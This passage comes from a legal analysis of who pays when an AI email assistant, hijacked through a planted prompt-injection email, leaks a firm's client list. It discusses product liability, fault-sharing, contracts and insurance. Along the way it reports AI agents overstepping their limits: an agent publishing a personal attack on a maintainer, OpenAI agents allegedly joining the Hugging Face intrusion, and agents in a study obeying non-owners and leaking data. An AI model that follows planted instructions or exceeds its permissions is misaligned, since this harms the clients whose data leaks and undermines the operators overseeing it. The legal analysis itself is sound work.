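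*Martinez* shows why courts moved away from that rule. A prominent label on the tire warned mechanics never to mount it on a slightly larger rim and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Roberto Martinez ignored every instruction on the label, though he believed the rim was the right size. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the jury's finding that the tire was defective, because a stronger bead would have prevented the explosion.

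The court relied on comment l to section 2 of the newer Restatement, under which a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Users may never see a warning, may not be paying attention, or may have too little reason to follow it. One of Goodrich's engineers agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings because people always encounter the design.

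All of these reasons apply to the email assistant. The employee may never have opened the documentation, and the client had no chance to read it. A warning to "be careful with untrusted email" is hard to follow when the assistant reads the email before the employee does. Cursor's advice to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor is more practical, but developers have to remember it every time.

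Disclosure still matters because jurors may weigh a product's warnings among other factors, and a clear warning that reduced leaks would also reduce the benefit of a safer default. Under comment l, an adequate warning will normally be enough when no safer design is reasonably possible. The platform therefore has a reason to argue both that it warned users and that prompt injection cannot be fixed.

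### "Nobody can fix prompt injection"

In Texas, this would be a complete defense if it meant that no safer assistant could exist, because a product with no safer alternative isn't unreasonably dangerous there as a matter of law. But under section 2(b), a client only has to propose an alternative that would have "reduced or avoided" the risk. The example's strict limit on new addresses would have prevented most of the leaks, even though the model would have remained just as easy to fool.

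The argument works better against a claimant who attacks the model. If the client says only that the assistant should have recognized the planted instructions, the platform can cite the research on why no model always recognizes them. The client avoids this reply by accepting that the model will sometimes fail and objecting to what the default let it do when it failed.

The platform has less protection in California, where it must persuade the jury that the assistant's benefits outweigh its risks even if it proves that no safer design was feasible. A jury could decide that an agent with free use of a hospital's mailbox shouldn't have been sold at all, although such a finding seems unlikely for ordinary business tools.

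A more promising argument for the platform is that the client's alternative would cause other harm. In *Martinez*, the court agreed that a maker shouldn't be liable for rejecting a design that would be equally or more dangerous in other circumstances, but it found enough evidence to support the jury's decision. A platform could argue that frequent prompts train people to approve everything, or that irritated customers turn off every protection at once. Anthropic's data on approval fatigue would support this for coding agents, but it wouldn't help much if the client proposed a strict limit on new addresses or a prompt that appears once a day.

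### "The customer could have switched protection on"

New York has a special rule for products with safety equipment that the buyer can add or leave out. Of existing laws, it most closely fits a protective setting that ships turned off.

The rule comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a reversing school bus hit a driver in the bus yard. The manufacturer offered a back-up alarm as an option. The driver's employer had declined it because the noise might annoy the neighbors, and had told drivers to sound the horn instead. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for selling the bus without the alarm.

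The New York Court of Appeals restated the rule's three conditions in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019). The buyer must know the product thoroughly and be "actually aware" that the safety feature is available. The product must have normal uses in which it isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature. And the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature for the use it plans. When all three conditions hold, the buyer is in a better position than the manufacturer to decide whether to do without it.

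An email assistant would probably meet the conditions for some buyers and not for others.

| Condition | Business with a security team | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the product thoroughly and knows that the protection exists | Probably, if the team reviewed the settings | Rarely |
| Has normal uses that are safe enough without the protection | Yes for a mailbox that accepts only internal mail; doubtful for a public one | Doubtful, because anyone can write to a personal mailbox |
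| Can weigh the benefits and risks for its own use | Probably | Unlikely |

The platform may struggle to meet the second condition even when the customer is sophisticated. A bus without an alarm is reasonably safe in a yard where nobody walks behind it, but most email assistants need the protection in everyday use because they read mail from strangers. The platform would have a stronger case for an agent that many customers use only on their own internal documents.

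A small firm without a security team would probably fail the first condition. In *Mariani v. Guardian Fences of WNY, Inc.* (New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2021), a truck without a back-up alarm reversed over a worker whose employer testified that he "didn't know" the alarm was available as an option. That testimony was enough to stop the dealer from winning without a trial, and the court didn't need to consider the other two conditions. A line in the platform's documentation would be weak proof that the firm's owner actually knew about a setting.

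The dealer in *Mariani* also argued that the truck met all federal, state and industry standards. The court found this insufficient without evidence that the truck was reasonably safe. A court could likewise find it insufficient for a platform to point to its competitors' equally permissive defaults. Breach of a safety regulation raises a separate question about proof of defect.

In *Fasolas*, the product's buyer wasn't its user. Elias Fasolas rented a small Bobcat loader, and a tree came through its open cab and killed him. The rental company had bought the loader without an optional protective door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000. The jury awarded his estate $1 million, but the court ordered a new trial of the design claim against the manufacturer and its distributor. The court held that a manufacturer can use the optional-equipment rule even when its buyer rents the product to the public,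 but did not decide whether Bobcat had met the rule's conditions.

Judge Rivera dissented because the renter never received the information he needed to judge the risk. Under the majority's approach, an administrator's informed decision to leave a protection off could defeat the claims of people who knew nothing about it, including employees and perhaps the firm's clients. Rivera would have allowed the defense only when the product's user knew enough to judge the risk, or when someone in the chain of distribution did and also controlled the product's use. A deployer controls its own systems much more closely than a rental company controls a customer's building site, so a platform selling to a well-informed business might have the defense even under Rivera's test.

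The rule defers to buyers' choices, as other parts of product law do. *Danger Is My Business* (2014) describes the public policy of giving consumers a wide range of products, including some that are cheaper but less safe. That policy is a good reason to let a firm turn off approvals, but little reason to turn them off by default. The bus company had considered the alarm and had a reason for refusing it, whereas a customer who never opens the settings page hasn't made the "well-considered decision" that excuses a manufacturer in New York.

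A platform using this defense could ask each business customer about the setting during installation, explain what could leak, and record the answer. Bobcat relied on a similar record, a delivery checklist that mentioned the door kit. Such a record would help prove that the customer knew the protection existed. It would be much weaker evidence that a consumer understood the product thoroughly, so for consumers the platform would do better to ship the protection on by default.

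## How is responsibility split among platform, deployer, connector maker and user?

A platform whose default is defective may still owe only part of the loss. A criminal planted the malicious instructions, the deployer connected the assistant to its mailbox, another company may have written the connector, and an employee may have clicked "approve". A defendant can argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation, which would end its own liability. It can also ask the jury to assign that person a share of the fault, which would only reduce what it pays.

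### Does the attacker's crime break the chain?

Courts once treated most deliberate crimes as breaking the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railroad spilled gasoline in a street and a man lit it with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railroad had no reason to expect arson.

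Under an important exception to the modern rule, set out in section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington had cut back the staff guarding an apartment building while crime in its hallways increased. An intruder then attacked a tenant, and a federal appeals court held the landlord liable. Guards are there to keep criminals out, so the intruder's crime didn't excuse the landlord's decision to cut them back.

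Courts have differed on whether a product's maker can be liable when criminals use the product to cause harm. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the Oklahoma City bombers' crime broke the causal chain between the sale of ammonium nitrate and the deaths. But in the *September 11 Litigation* (2003), a trial judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too easy to force. He reasoned that Boeing should have foreseen that intruders might take over a cockpit and crash the plane.

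The email assistant is much closer to the cockpit door. An approval prompt for messages to new addresses exists largely to stop outsiders from using the assistant to extract data, so a platform that left it off would struggle to shift blame to an outsider who did exactly that. The platform would have a better argument if the attacker had logged in with an employee's stolen password, because someone who controls the account can also approve the message.

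The platform might add that nobody could have predicted this particular email. A common reply is that a company only has to foresee the general kind of failure. Yao accepts that this reply helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

### How do states divide fault?

Under comparative fault, jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the court adjusts the damages to match. The clients on the leaked list did nothing wrong, so their damages would not be reduced for their own conduct. The firm's might be. If it sued the platform for lost business and jurors found it 30% at fault, it would recover at most 70% of its loss. In most states, a claimant recovers nothing once its share reaches or passes 50%, depending on the state. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia generally bar a negligence claim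 by anyone who was careless at all.

States differ on whether jurors should also assign a share of responsibility to an attacker who will never pay. This could matter more to the clients than any dispute between the firm and the platform.

In Tennessee, jurors can't assign the attacker a share of the fault if the attack was the foreseeable risk that the defendant carelessly created. The state's highest court adopted that rule in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), after a psychiatric patient attacked a nurse. It reasoned that defendants would have less incentive to prevent an attack if jurors could put most of the blame on the attacker.

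Texas lets a defendant name even an unknown criminal as a "responsible third party", and jurors then assign that person a percentage of the responsibility. A defendant that is no more than 50% responsible usually pays only its own share. If jurors assigned 60% to the attacker, the clients would lose 60% of their compensation.

California's rule depends on the type of loss. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), jurors gave 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a bar customer, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. An appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. But defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, so a client could collect the full cost of a fraud from either the platform or the firm. Whichever paid could then ask the other to contribute.

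Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability favors the victim by making a defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. This seems the better rule for permission defaults. The attacker will nearly always deserve most of the moral blame, so if every defendant could subtract the attacker's share, platforms would pay least for omitting the precautions designed to stop attackers. But a defendant can fairly object that it would pay for far more than its own mistake.

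### What does the deployer owe?

The firm is probably the easiest defendant for its clients to sue, because it collected their data and promised them a service. In a state that follows *Dittman*, they could recover financial losses if they proved the firm was careless, for instance by connecting the assistant without checking whether it could email strangers. A two-person firm could answer that it cannot test a language model and reasonably relied on the company selling one. Jurors would expect more of a hospital or a bank with a security team.

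The clients might try to avoid proving carelessness by treating the assistant like an employee. An employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense, so the clients would still have to show that the firm used the tool carelessly.

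*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited for a broader rule than it supports. The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But the tribunal ordered the airline to pay because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot was also doing the job the airline had given it, whereas the email assistant was following a stranger's instructions.

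If a court borrowed from employment law, the analogy might help the firm. An employer generally isn't liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", leaving the job for some unrelated purpose. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to such an employee, and also connects these cases to the developer's strict product liability. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent left the task the user had authorized. The email assistant's log would contain a request for a summary, followed by a message that nobody at the firm had asked for.

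Data protection law gives the firm its own duties. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when certain unencrypted data is stolen because a business lacked reasonable security. The act mainly covers businesses with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or data on very large numbers of people, so it doesn't apply to most small firms.

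Breach-notice laws apply much more broadly. Every state requires businesses to tell people when specified data leaks, typically a name with a Social Security number or bank details. A list of names and business email addresses usually wouldn't trigger these laws. The business that owns the data usually has to notify the people affected, while a vendor holding the data has to notify that business. Since January 2026, California has generally required notice within 30 days of discovery. A firm that waits too long commits a separate violation, even if the platform caused the leak.

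### Did the deployer choose the access?

The platform's main argument against the firm is that the firm decided to connect its mailbox. *Agents of Chaos* divides the roles similarly, with the model's supplier shaping an agent through training and the owner shaping it through instructions, tool permissions and deployment settings. That description fits the study's own experiment, in which the team deliberately gave agents built with OpenClaw unrestricted command access and no limits on their tools. When 20 researchers probed the agents over two weeks, some of the agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who weren't their owners. A business that set up its agents this way would deserve much of the blame for a leak.

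The firm in the email example chose only to connect a mailbox, but the platform chose to let the assistant write to strangers without approval. If the platform had asked for that permission separately during setup, the firm's agreement would count for much more. The clients agreed to nothing, so the firm's choice affects how it shares the loss with the platform, not whether the clients should bear it.

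Industry guidance calls the problem a "shared responsibility". In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum gives model developers the job of anticipating likely uses and improving defenses against prompt injection. Deployers can apply least privilege, isolate agents and monitor them. Users decide what agents are for, and the potential damage "scales directly" with the trust and permissions they grant. The brief describes toolmakers but gives them no specific tasks.

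This is reasonable security advice, since several parties can each prevent a leak, but it includes no rule for who should pay when two of them fail. However, the Forum also recommends matching guidance to the parts of the system each party directly controls, and the platform directly controls the permission default.

The Forum uses "deployer" for a company that serves an agent to users. The seller of the email assistant fits that definition, and the small firm is closer to a user. On that reading, the Forum's division of work makes the platform responsible for applying least privilege. A platform that cited the brief against a small customer might therefore strengthen the customer's case.

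### Snowflake and optional security

The closest precedent is a non-AI case involving Snowflake, which runs a cloud platform where other companies store data. Between about April and June 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts. *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, from the US District Court for the District of Montana, describes allegations that they took personal information about more than 500 million people.

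The affected accounts didn't use multi-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone. Snowflake offered this protection, but the *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024) alleges that it "did not automatically require" customers to use it. The email platform also left it to customers to turn on a safer setting.

Both sides have a plausible argument. According to BTW Media, the security company Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customers' compromised credentials and found no evidence that the thieves got in by breaching Snowflake's own corporate systems. But Snowflake controlled the login system and its defaults, and it later made the second login step the default for users of new accounts. Under the federal rules of evidence, claimants generally can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they can use it to show that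 a safer default was feasible if the company denies it.

In October 2025 Judge Brian Morris refused to dismiss consumers' lawsuits over the Snowflake data breach, leaving the platform and its deployers as defendants in the same litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the consumers had shown standing and that at least 165 organizations were affected. Claims under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts survived, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). Snowflake's customers Ticketmaster and LendingTree must also keep defending against negligence and other claims, as Grande (2025) reports in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*.

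Among Snowflake's customers, Advance Auto Parts settled for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). In December 2025, Morris dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at both sides' request, in an *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). He made a similar order for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs. AT&T's $177 million settlement received final approval in October 2026, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. Only about $28 million of that relates to the Snowflake breach, and the rest concerns a different leak.

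The remaining claims are still some way from trial, and no jury has yet divided fault between Snowflake and its customers. Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports that this year Morris ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for discovery abuses. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that in November a federal appeals court held that the way LendingTree's websites had presented their terms prevented the company from forcing its customers into arbitration.

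The rulings so far help people suing an agent platform. Snowflake couldn't get the claims dismissed, even though it could blame large companies that had lost control of their passwords. The platform in the email example could less easily blame its customer, a small firm whose passwords nobody stole. But the Snowflake rulings, like the one in *Garcia*, came on motions to dismiss, so they don't establish that Snowflake's default was careless.

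Other data breach cases weaken a platform's claim that it owes no duty of care to its customers' clients. In the *Accellion* litigation, criminals allegedly exploited flaws in a file-transfer product used by businesses. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024) reports that a judge found it plausible that the software company owed a duty of care to the consumers whose data was exposed. In July 2025, another judge let negligence claims proceed against the maker of MOVEit, a similar product, but dismissed some statutory claims, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025). Both cases concern alleged security flaws, so they are closer to EchoLeak than to a permission default that worked as intended.

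### Connector makers and model developers

Connector makers and model developers supply components of someone else's product. Under Section 5 of the Restatement's product liability rules, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

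The rule protects suppliers of general-purpose parts. In the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996), a federal appeals court held that DuPont wasn't liable for jaw implants that another company had made with its Teflon. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of businesses would similarly argue that the model is useful for many tasks and that the platform decided to give it access to a mailbox and permission to send email.

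That argument weakens when the developer helps design the agent. The judge in *Garcia* let the mother proceed against Google as a component maker because she alleged Google had substantially participated in integrating its language models into Character.AI. The argument would fail completely for a company that builds both the model and the agent, because that company would face the claim as the platform.

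A connector can itself be defective if it requests more access than it needs for its purpose. If a mailbox connector sold for summarizing email also requires permission to send it, the client could propose a read-only version as the safer design. The GitHub connector is a harder case, because users could have narrowed its access themselves.

When two connectors are dangerous only in combination, the natural defendant is whoever combined them. That is the platform if it bundled them, or the deploying firm if it installed them separately. But a platform that invites customers to add connectors could still foresee dangerous combinations and warn about them. Volunteers who publish free connectors are less exposed to strict product liability because they usually aren't commercial sellers.

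The platform can't avoid liability just by blaming a supplier. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's owner was injured when a wheel that Buick had bought from another company collapsed. New York's highest court held that Buick was responsible for the finished car and should have inspected it. Similarly, an agent platform chooses its model and can test how often the model follows planted instructions.

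### When the user approves the action or widens access

If the employee approved the message to the stranger, the platform would argue that the employee made the final decision. But foreseeable carelessness rarely breaks the chain of causation, and about 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Jurors would probably focus on what the employee saw. An employee who approved "Send client list to an address you have never used?" looks careless, but approving an unexplained technical request looks like a normal mistake.

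The clients wouldn't gain much by suing the employee, because the firm is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work and is more likely to have money or insurance. Jurors can therefore usually treat the employee's share of responsibility as the firm's. A consumer using a personal assistant has no employer to take on that share, so a careless approval would reduce the consumer's compensation.

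Widening an agent's access is more deliberate than approving one message. New York's highest court drew a useful distinction in two cases about machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), it held that a manufacturer wasn't liable for an injury that resulted from an employer cutting a hole in a molding machine's safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go ahead because there was evidence that the maker had designed the forklift to be used without the guard.

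An "Always Allow" button resembles the removable guard because the platform built it, offered it and expected people to use it. A customer who rewrote the agent's code to bypass approvals would be more like the employer with the cut gate. The platform's best defense would be that customers need the option for legitimate work and that the platform clearly explained the danger.

A user can also widen an agent's access through vague instructions. Yao describes a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected. The operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, respond to activity on GitHub and write blog posts, and hadn't reviewed the post before it appeared. The operator may never have wanted an attack, but a harmful post is much easier to foresee when an agent has permission to publish unreviewed text than when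 it has only been asked to summarize the morning's mail.

### AB 316 and the Hugging Face case

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, largely prevents the parties from blaming the AI by barring the defense that it acted autonomously. The section also covers defendants that only used the AI, so the firm loses that defense along with the platform and the model developer.

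AB 316 would make only a modest difference to the email case. It would stop the firm from arguing that it isn't responsible because no person decided to send the list. It wouldn't stop the platform from blaming the attacker or the firm's settings. Yao notes that AB 316 also doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies more heavily on AB 316 in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI had run its tests without the classifiers it normally uses to block risky cyber activity. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI allegedly took a compromised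 internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The main difference from a prompt injection case is that nobody outside OpenAI had hijacked those agents. With no attacker to blame, OpenAI would have had an obvious defense in arguing that its AI acted autonomously. OpenAI also built the models, ran the agents and set their restrictions, so there is no separate deployer to share the fault. The claim is that OpenAI broke a computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, and a platform whose assistant leaks a customer's own mailbox hasn't obviously done anything similar.

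The lawsuit also won't show how to compensate a victim, because the group is seeking court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, not damages. The group bases its right to sue on the staff time it spent responding to the incident. Hugging Face hasn't joined the suit.

California's own lawsuit, filed in November, argues that the attack was foreseeable, a point that could matter more for permission defaults. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both this argument and the state's allegation that OpenAI had reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That reply could also hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because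 a problem the whole industry recognizes is easier to foresee.

### Three versions of the email assistant

No jury has divided fault for a leak like this one, so the percentages below are estimates. They assume that the clients can recover financial losses, that the connector works as it should, and that the clients lose the $20,000 from the earlier example. The firm's share includes its employee's. The final column assumes that jurors assign the attacker 60% of the fault and that each defendant pays only its own share.

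| What happened | Platform's share | Firm's share | Paid if the attacker gets no share | Paid if the attacker gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default untouched | 80% | 20% | Platform $16,000; firm $4,000 | Platform $6,400; firm $1,600 |
| Warning ignored | 55% | 45% | Platform $11,000; firm $9,000 | Platform $4,400; firm $3,600 |
| Access widened | 20% | 80% | Platform $4,000; firm $16,000 | Platform $1,600; firm $6,400 |

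When the firm leaves the default unchanged, the platform has made the decision that mattered, and it could have changed the default for all 100,000 customers at once. The firm keeps some responsibility because it gave software it hadn't checked access to its clients' data. Its share could fall to zero if the setup process never showed that the assistant could email strangers, but could rise well above 20% for a large company that had reviewed the permissions and accepted them.

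In the "warning ignored" version, the setup screen explains that a planted email could make the assistant leak data and offers to require approval for new addresses. The owner skips it. That makes the firm much more responsible, but the platform still shipped the riskier setting, and *Martinez* shows that a warning doesn't excuse a danger the maker could reasonably have designed out. If the warning appeared only in the online documentation, responsibility should be split roughly as it is for an untouched default.

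In the "access widened" version, the assistant ships with approval required for new addresses, and the owner turns that requirement off to save time. The firm has therefore removed the protection that would probably have stopped the leak. The platform's 20% reflects the chance that jurors would fault it for making the protection too easy to remove or for failing to explain the consequences. That share might reach 40% if approval prompts were so frequent that most customers turned them off, or it might be close to zero if the owner had to confirm a specific warning before turning them off.

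In a state with joint liability, these shares matter less to the clients. If the firm went bankrupt after widening the access, clients in California could collect all $20,000 from a platform that was only 20% at fault. The platform could ask the firm to contribute $16,000, but would probably recover little of it. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the clients would bear that loss, though they had no say in any of the settings.

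## Can contracts and insurance move the loss?

A contract can override a jury's division of fault. The platform wrote its contract with the firm, and the firm's owner probably accepted it with a click. Under common terms, a firm that is 20% at fault can end up paying almost all of the loss.

### What the terms provide

OpenAI changed the terms for its personal agents, called Dots, on 30 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, users must now give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor the agent, and they are liable for its transactions. OpenAI's service terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also make customers "solely responsible" for the actions they take using apps, OpenAI's name for connectors. xAI makes its business customers responsible for everything they or their permitted users do in their accounts.

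These clauses fit ordinary mistakes better than prompt injection. When a stranger's email makes the assistant send out a client list, it is unclear whether the customer "took" that action. Courts often read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them, so the customer could argue that it did not. A clause that makes the customer liable for whatever the agent does would weaken that argument.

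Platforms also limit what they owe if they are at fault. Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied their consumer products "as is", without promising that they will work safely. OpenClaw is free software, and its license disclaims all liability. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of six months of payments or $100, and OpenAI's standard business contract capped it at twelve months of fees. For beta services, OpenAI's business terms exclude liability altogether, according to ConductAtlas.

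The exceptions to a liability cap matter as much as its amount. ConductAtlas lists three in OpenAI's business terms, and data leaks are not among them: gross negligence or willful misconduct, indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), and money the customer owes. OpenAI does indemnify business customers against some intellectual property claims over its models' output, but that promise doesn't cover leaked data. Large customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a firm paying $240 a year can't.

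Even a large customer should check how its contract defines a breach. If the definition requires someone to break into the platform's systems, a prompt injection may not qualify, because the assistant used access the customer had given it. A definition that covers any unauthorized disclosure would protect the customer better.

According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms also exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides. That could defeat the largest claim by the firm in the email example. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into a marketing company's systems, which held a customer's list of almost half a million email addresses. A federal appeals court held that the lost value of the list was a consequential loss, so the contract barred the claim. The firm would face the same objection if it claimed for the lost value of its own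 list, and probably if it claimed for lost profits from clients who left.

### Who is bound?

The firm's clients never agreed to the platform's terms, so a $240 cap in those terms doesn't limit what they can recover from the platform. An arbitration clause generally doesn't bind them either. The table shows who is normally party to each contract.

| Contract | Binds | Normally doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
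| Platform's business terms | Platform and deployer | Deployer's clients |
| Platform's consumer terms | Platform and user | People whose data is in the user's mailbox |
| Model developer's terms | Developer and platform | Deployer, user and clients |
| Platform's terms for connector makers | Platform and connector maker | Deployer and clients |

One company can appear in several rows. OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications, so a platform that rents a model from OpenAI is also a customer with a capped claim. If the clients win $20,000 from that platform, the platform may be unable to recover much from OpenAI. Connector makers accept separate terms. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* apply to anyone who creates an app, including one that connects through the Model Context Protocol.

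The cap doesn't bind the clients, but it can still determine who ultimately bears their loss. In a state that lets the clients collect their whole $20,000 from either defendant, they might collect it all from the firm. Under the earlier 80/20 split for an untouched default, the firm would then normally ask the platform for $16,000. If the cap also covers that claim, the firm recovers only $240 and bears $19,760.

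If the clients collect from the platform instead, the platform could ask the firm for $4,000. But if the firm had promised to indemnify the platform against claims arising from the firm's use of the assistant, the platform might demand the full $20,000. A liability cap with an exception for indemnities, like OpenAI's, wouldn't limit that demand.

Courts read promises to reimburse a company narrowly when the company's own carelessness caused the loss. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court required the parties to state specifically in the contract that they intended to cover such losses. A vague promise to cover claims "arising from use of the service" probably wouldn't be enough in Texas.

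### JPMorgan and the other banks

Banks have written more explicit terms for agents than many agent platforms. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses an agent on the bank's systems is responsible if the agent misinterprets instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". Those categories cover most of what a hijacked agent does. The agent must also identify itself as an AI and label its traffic.

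As well as relying on the clause, JPMorgan blocks outside agents it detects using customers' passwords, though customers can still share data through approved services, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on the day JPMorgan's chief executive announced this policy, the bank warned that customers who gave an agent their credentials would bear the resulting losses.

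Other banks have taken similar positions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorize. Citi added a warning about third-party agents to its online user agreement in November, according to *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). PYMNTS reported in December that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

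The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if the consumer reports the problem promptly, and a contract can't waive that protection. JPMorgan's terms also preserve the bank's legal obligations to its clients.

It is unclear whether a hijacked agent's payment counts as unauthorized. The rules generally exclude transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a banking trade group, raises the possibility that consumers lose the protection when they hand their credentials to an agent. But a consumer could reply that they trusted the platform and never gave access to the stranger who planted the instructions. That seems the better argument in a case of prompt injection, though it is weaker when the agent misinterpreted its user's request.

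JPMorgan also tries to shift losses to companies that access its customers' data. Anyone who uses the bank's systems to view someone else's account must reimburse the bank for resulting losses, including those from a later breach of the user's own systems. The terms classify the costs of investigation, notification and credit monitoring as direct damages, which avoids part of the problem in *Silverpop*. A firm with enough bargaining power could ask an agent platform for the same wording.

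That promise appears on a web page, and the bank treats access to the data as acceptance. Courts are often reluctant to bind consumers that way. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court applying New York law held a company to conditions it knew about when it repeatedly collected another company's data. New York law also governs JPMorgan's terms, and a large agent platform could hardly claim not to know about them after the bank's public warnings.

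### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

American courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, with some exceptions. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire alarm company ignored a signal from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that neither a disclaimer nor a cap could protect the company if it had been grossly negligent, meaning that it had shown reckless disregard for others' rights.

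Carelessly choosing a bad default probably wouldn't meet that standard. The firm would have a better case if the platform knew that real attackers were extracting customers' data and still didn't change the setting. A few warnings from researchers about demonstrated attacks would be weaker evidence, especially if the platform had considered them and kept the default for a documented reason.

Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, meaning an extremely one-sided term that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. Businesses rarely win on this ground, but *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982) is an encouraging exception for a small firm. A farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that didn't work properly, and the seller relied on disclaimers in its printed form. A California appeals court refused to enforce them, partly because the buyer had little bargaining power and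 knew much less about the machine.

The firm in the email example also knows much less than the platform and couldn't negotiate. The platform would answer that a customer paying $240 can't expect insurance for a whole business, and that a cap keeps the price low. A court might accept that argument for the cap but reject an indemnity that made the firm pay for the platform's own mistake.

Contract terms do less to limit liability for physical injuries. Under section 18 of the Restatement's product liability rules, a seller's disclaimer doesn't defeat an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person. A consumer injured by a stalker who used leaked data to find them could therefore bring a product liability claim even after accepting an "as is" clause.

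European law protects consumers more systematically. Under the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A clause making consumers pay for every action of a hijacked agent would be open to challenge, particularly if the platform chose the permission that allowed the action. The directive doesn't protect businesses, but some national laws do. German courts review standard terms between businesses, and Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a company that uses standard terms to limit its liability for negligence to show that the limit is reasonable.

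The new Product Liability Directive goes further for the harm it covers. A manufacturer can't use any contract term against the victim, as ActuIA explains, so an individual claiming for a covered injury could ignore the platform's cap. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the firm's claim for lost business would still depend on its contract.

### Would insurance cover the leak?

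A firm that can't recover from the platform may be able to claim on its own insurance. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* classifies an agent leaking internal documents as a cyber risk, and an agent sending a settlement offer to the wrong person as a risk for errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. A leak by a technology company's product could involve both types of insurance.

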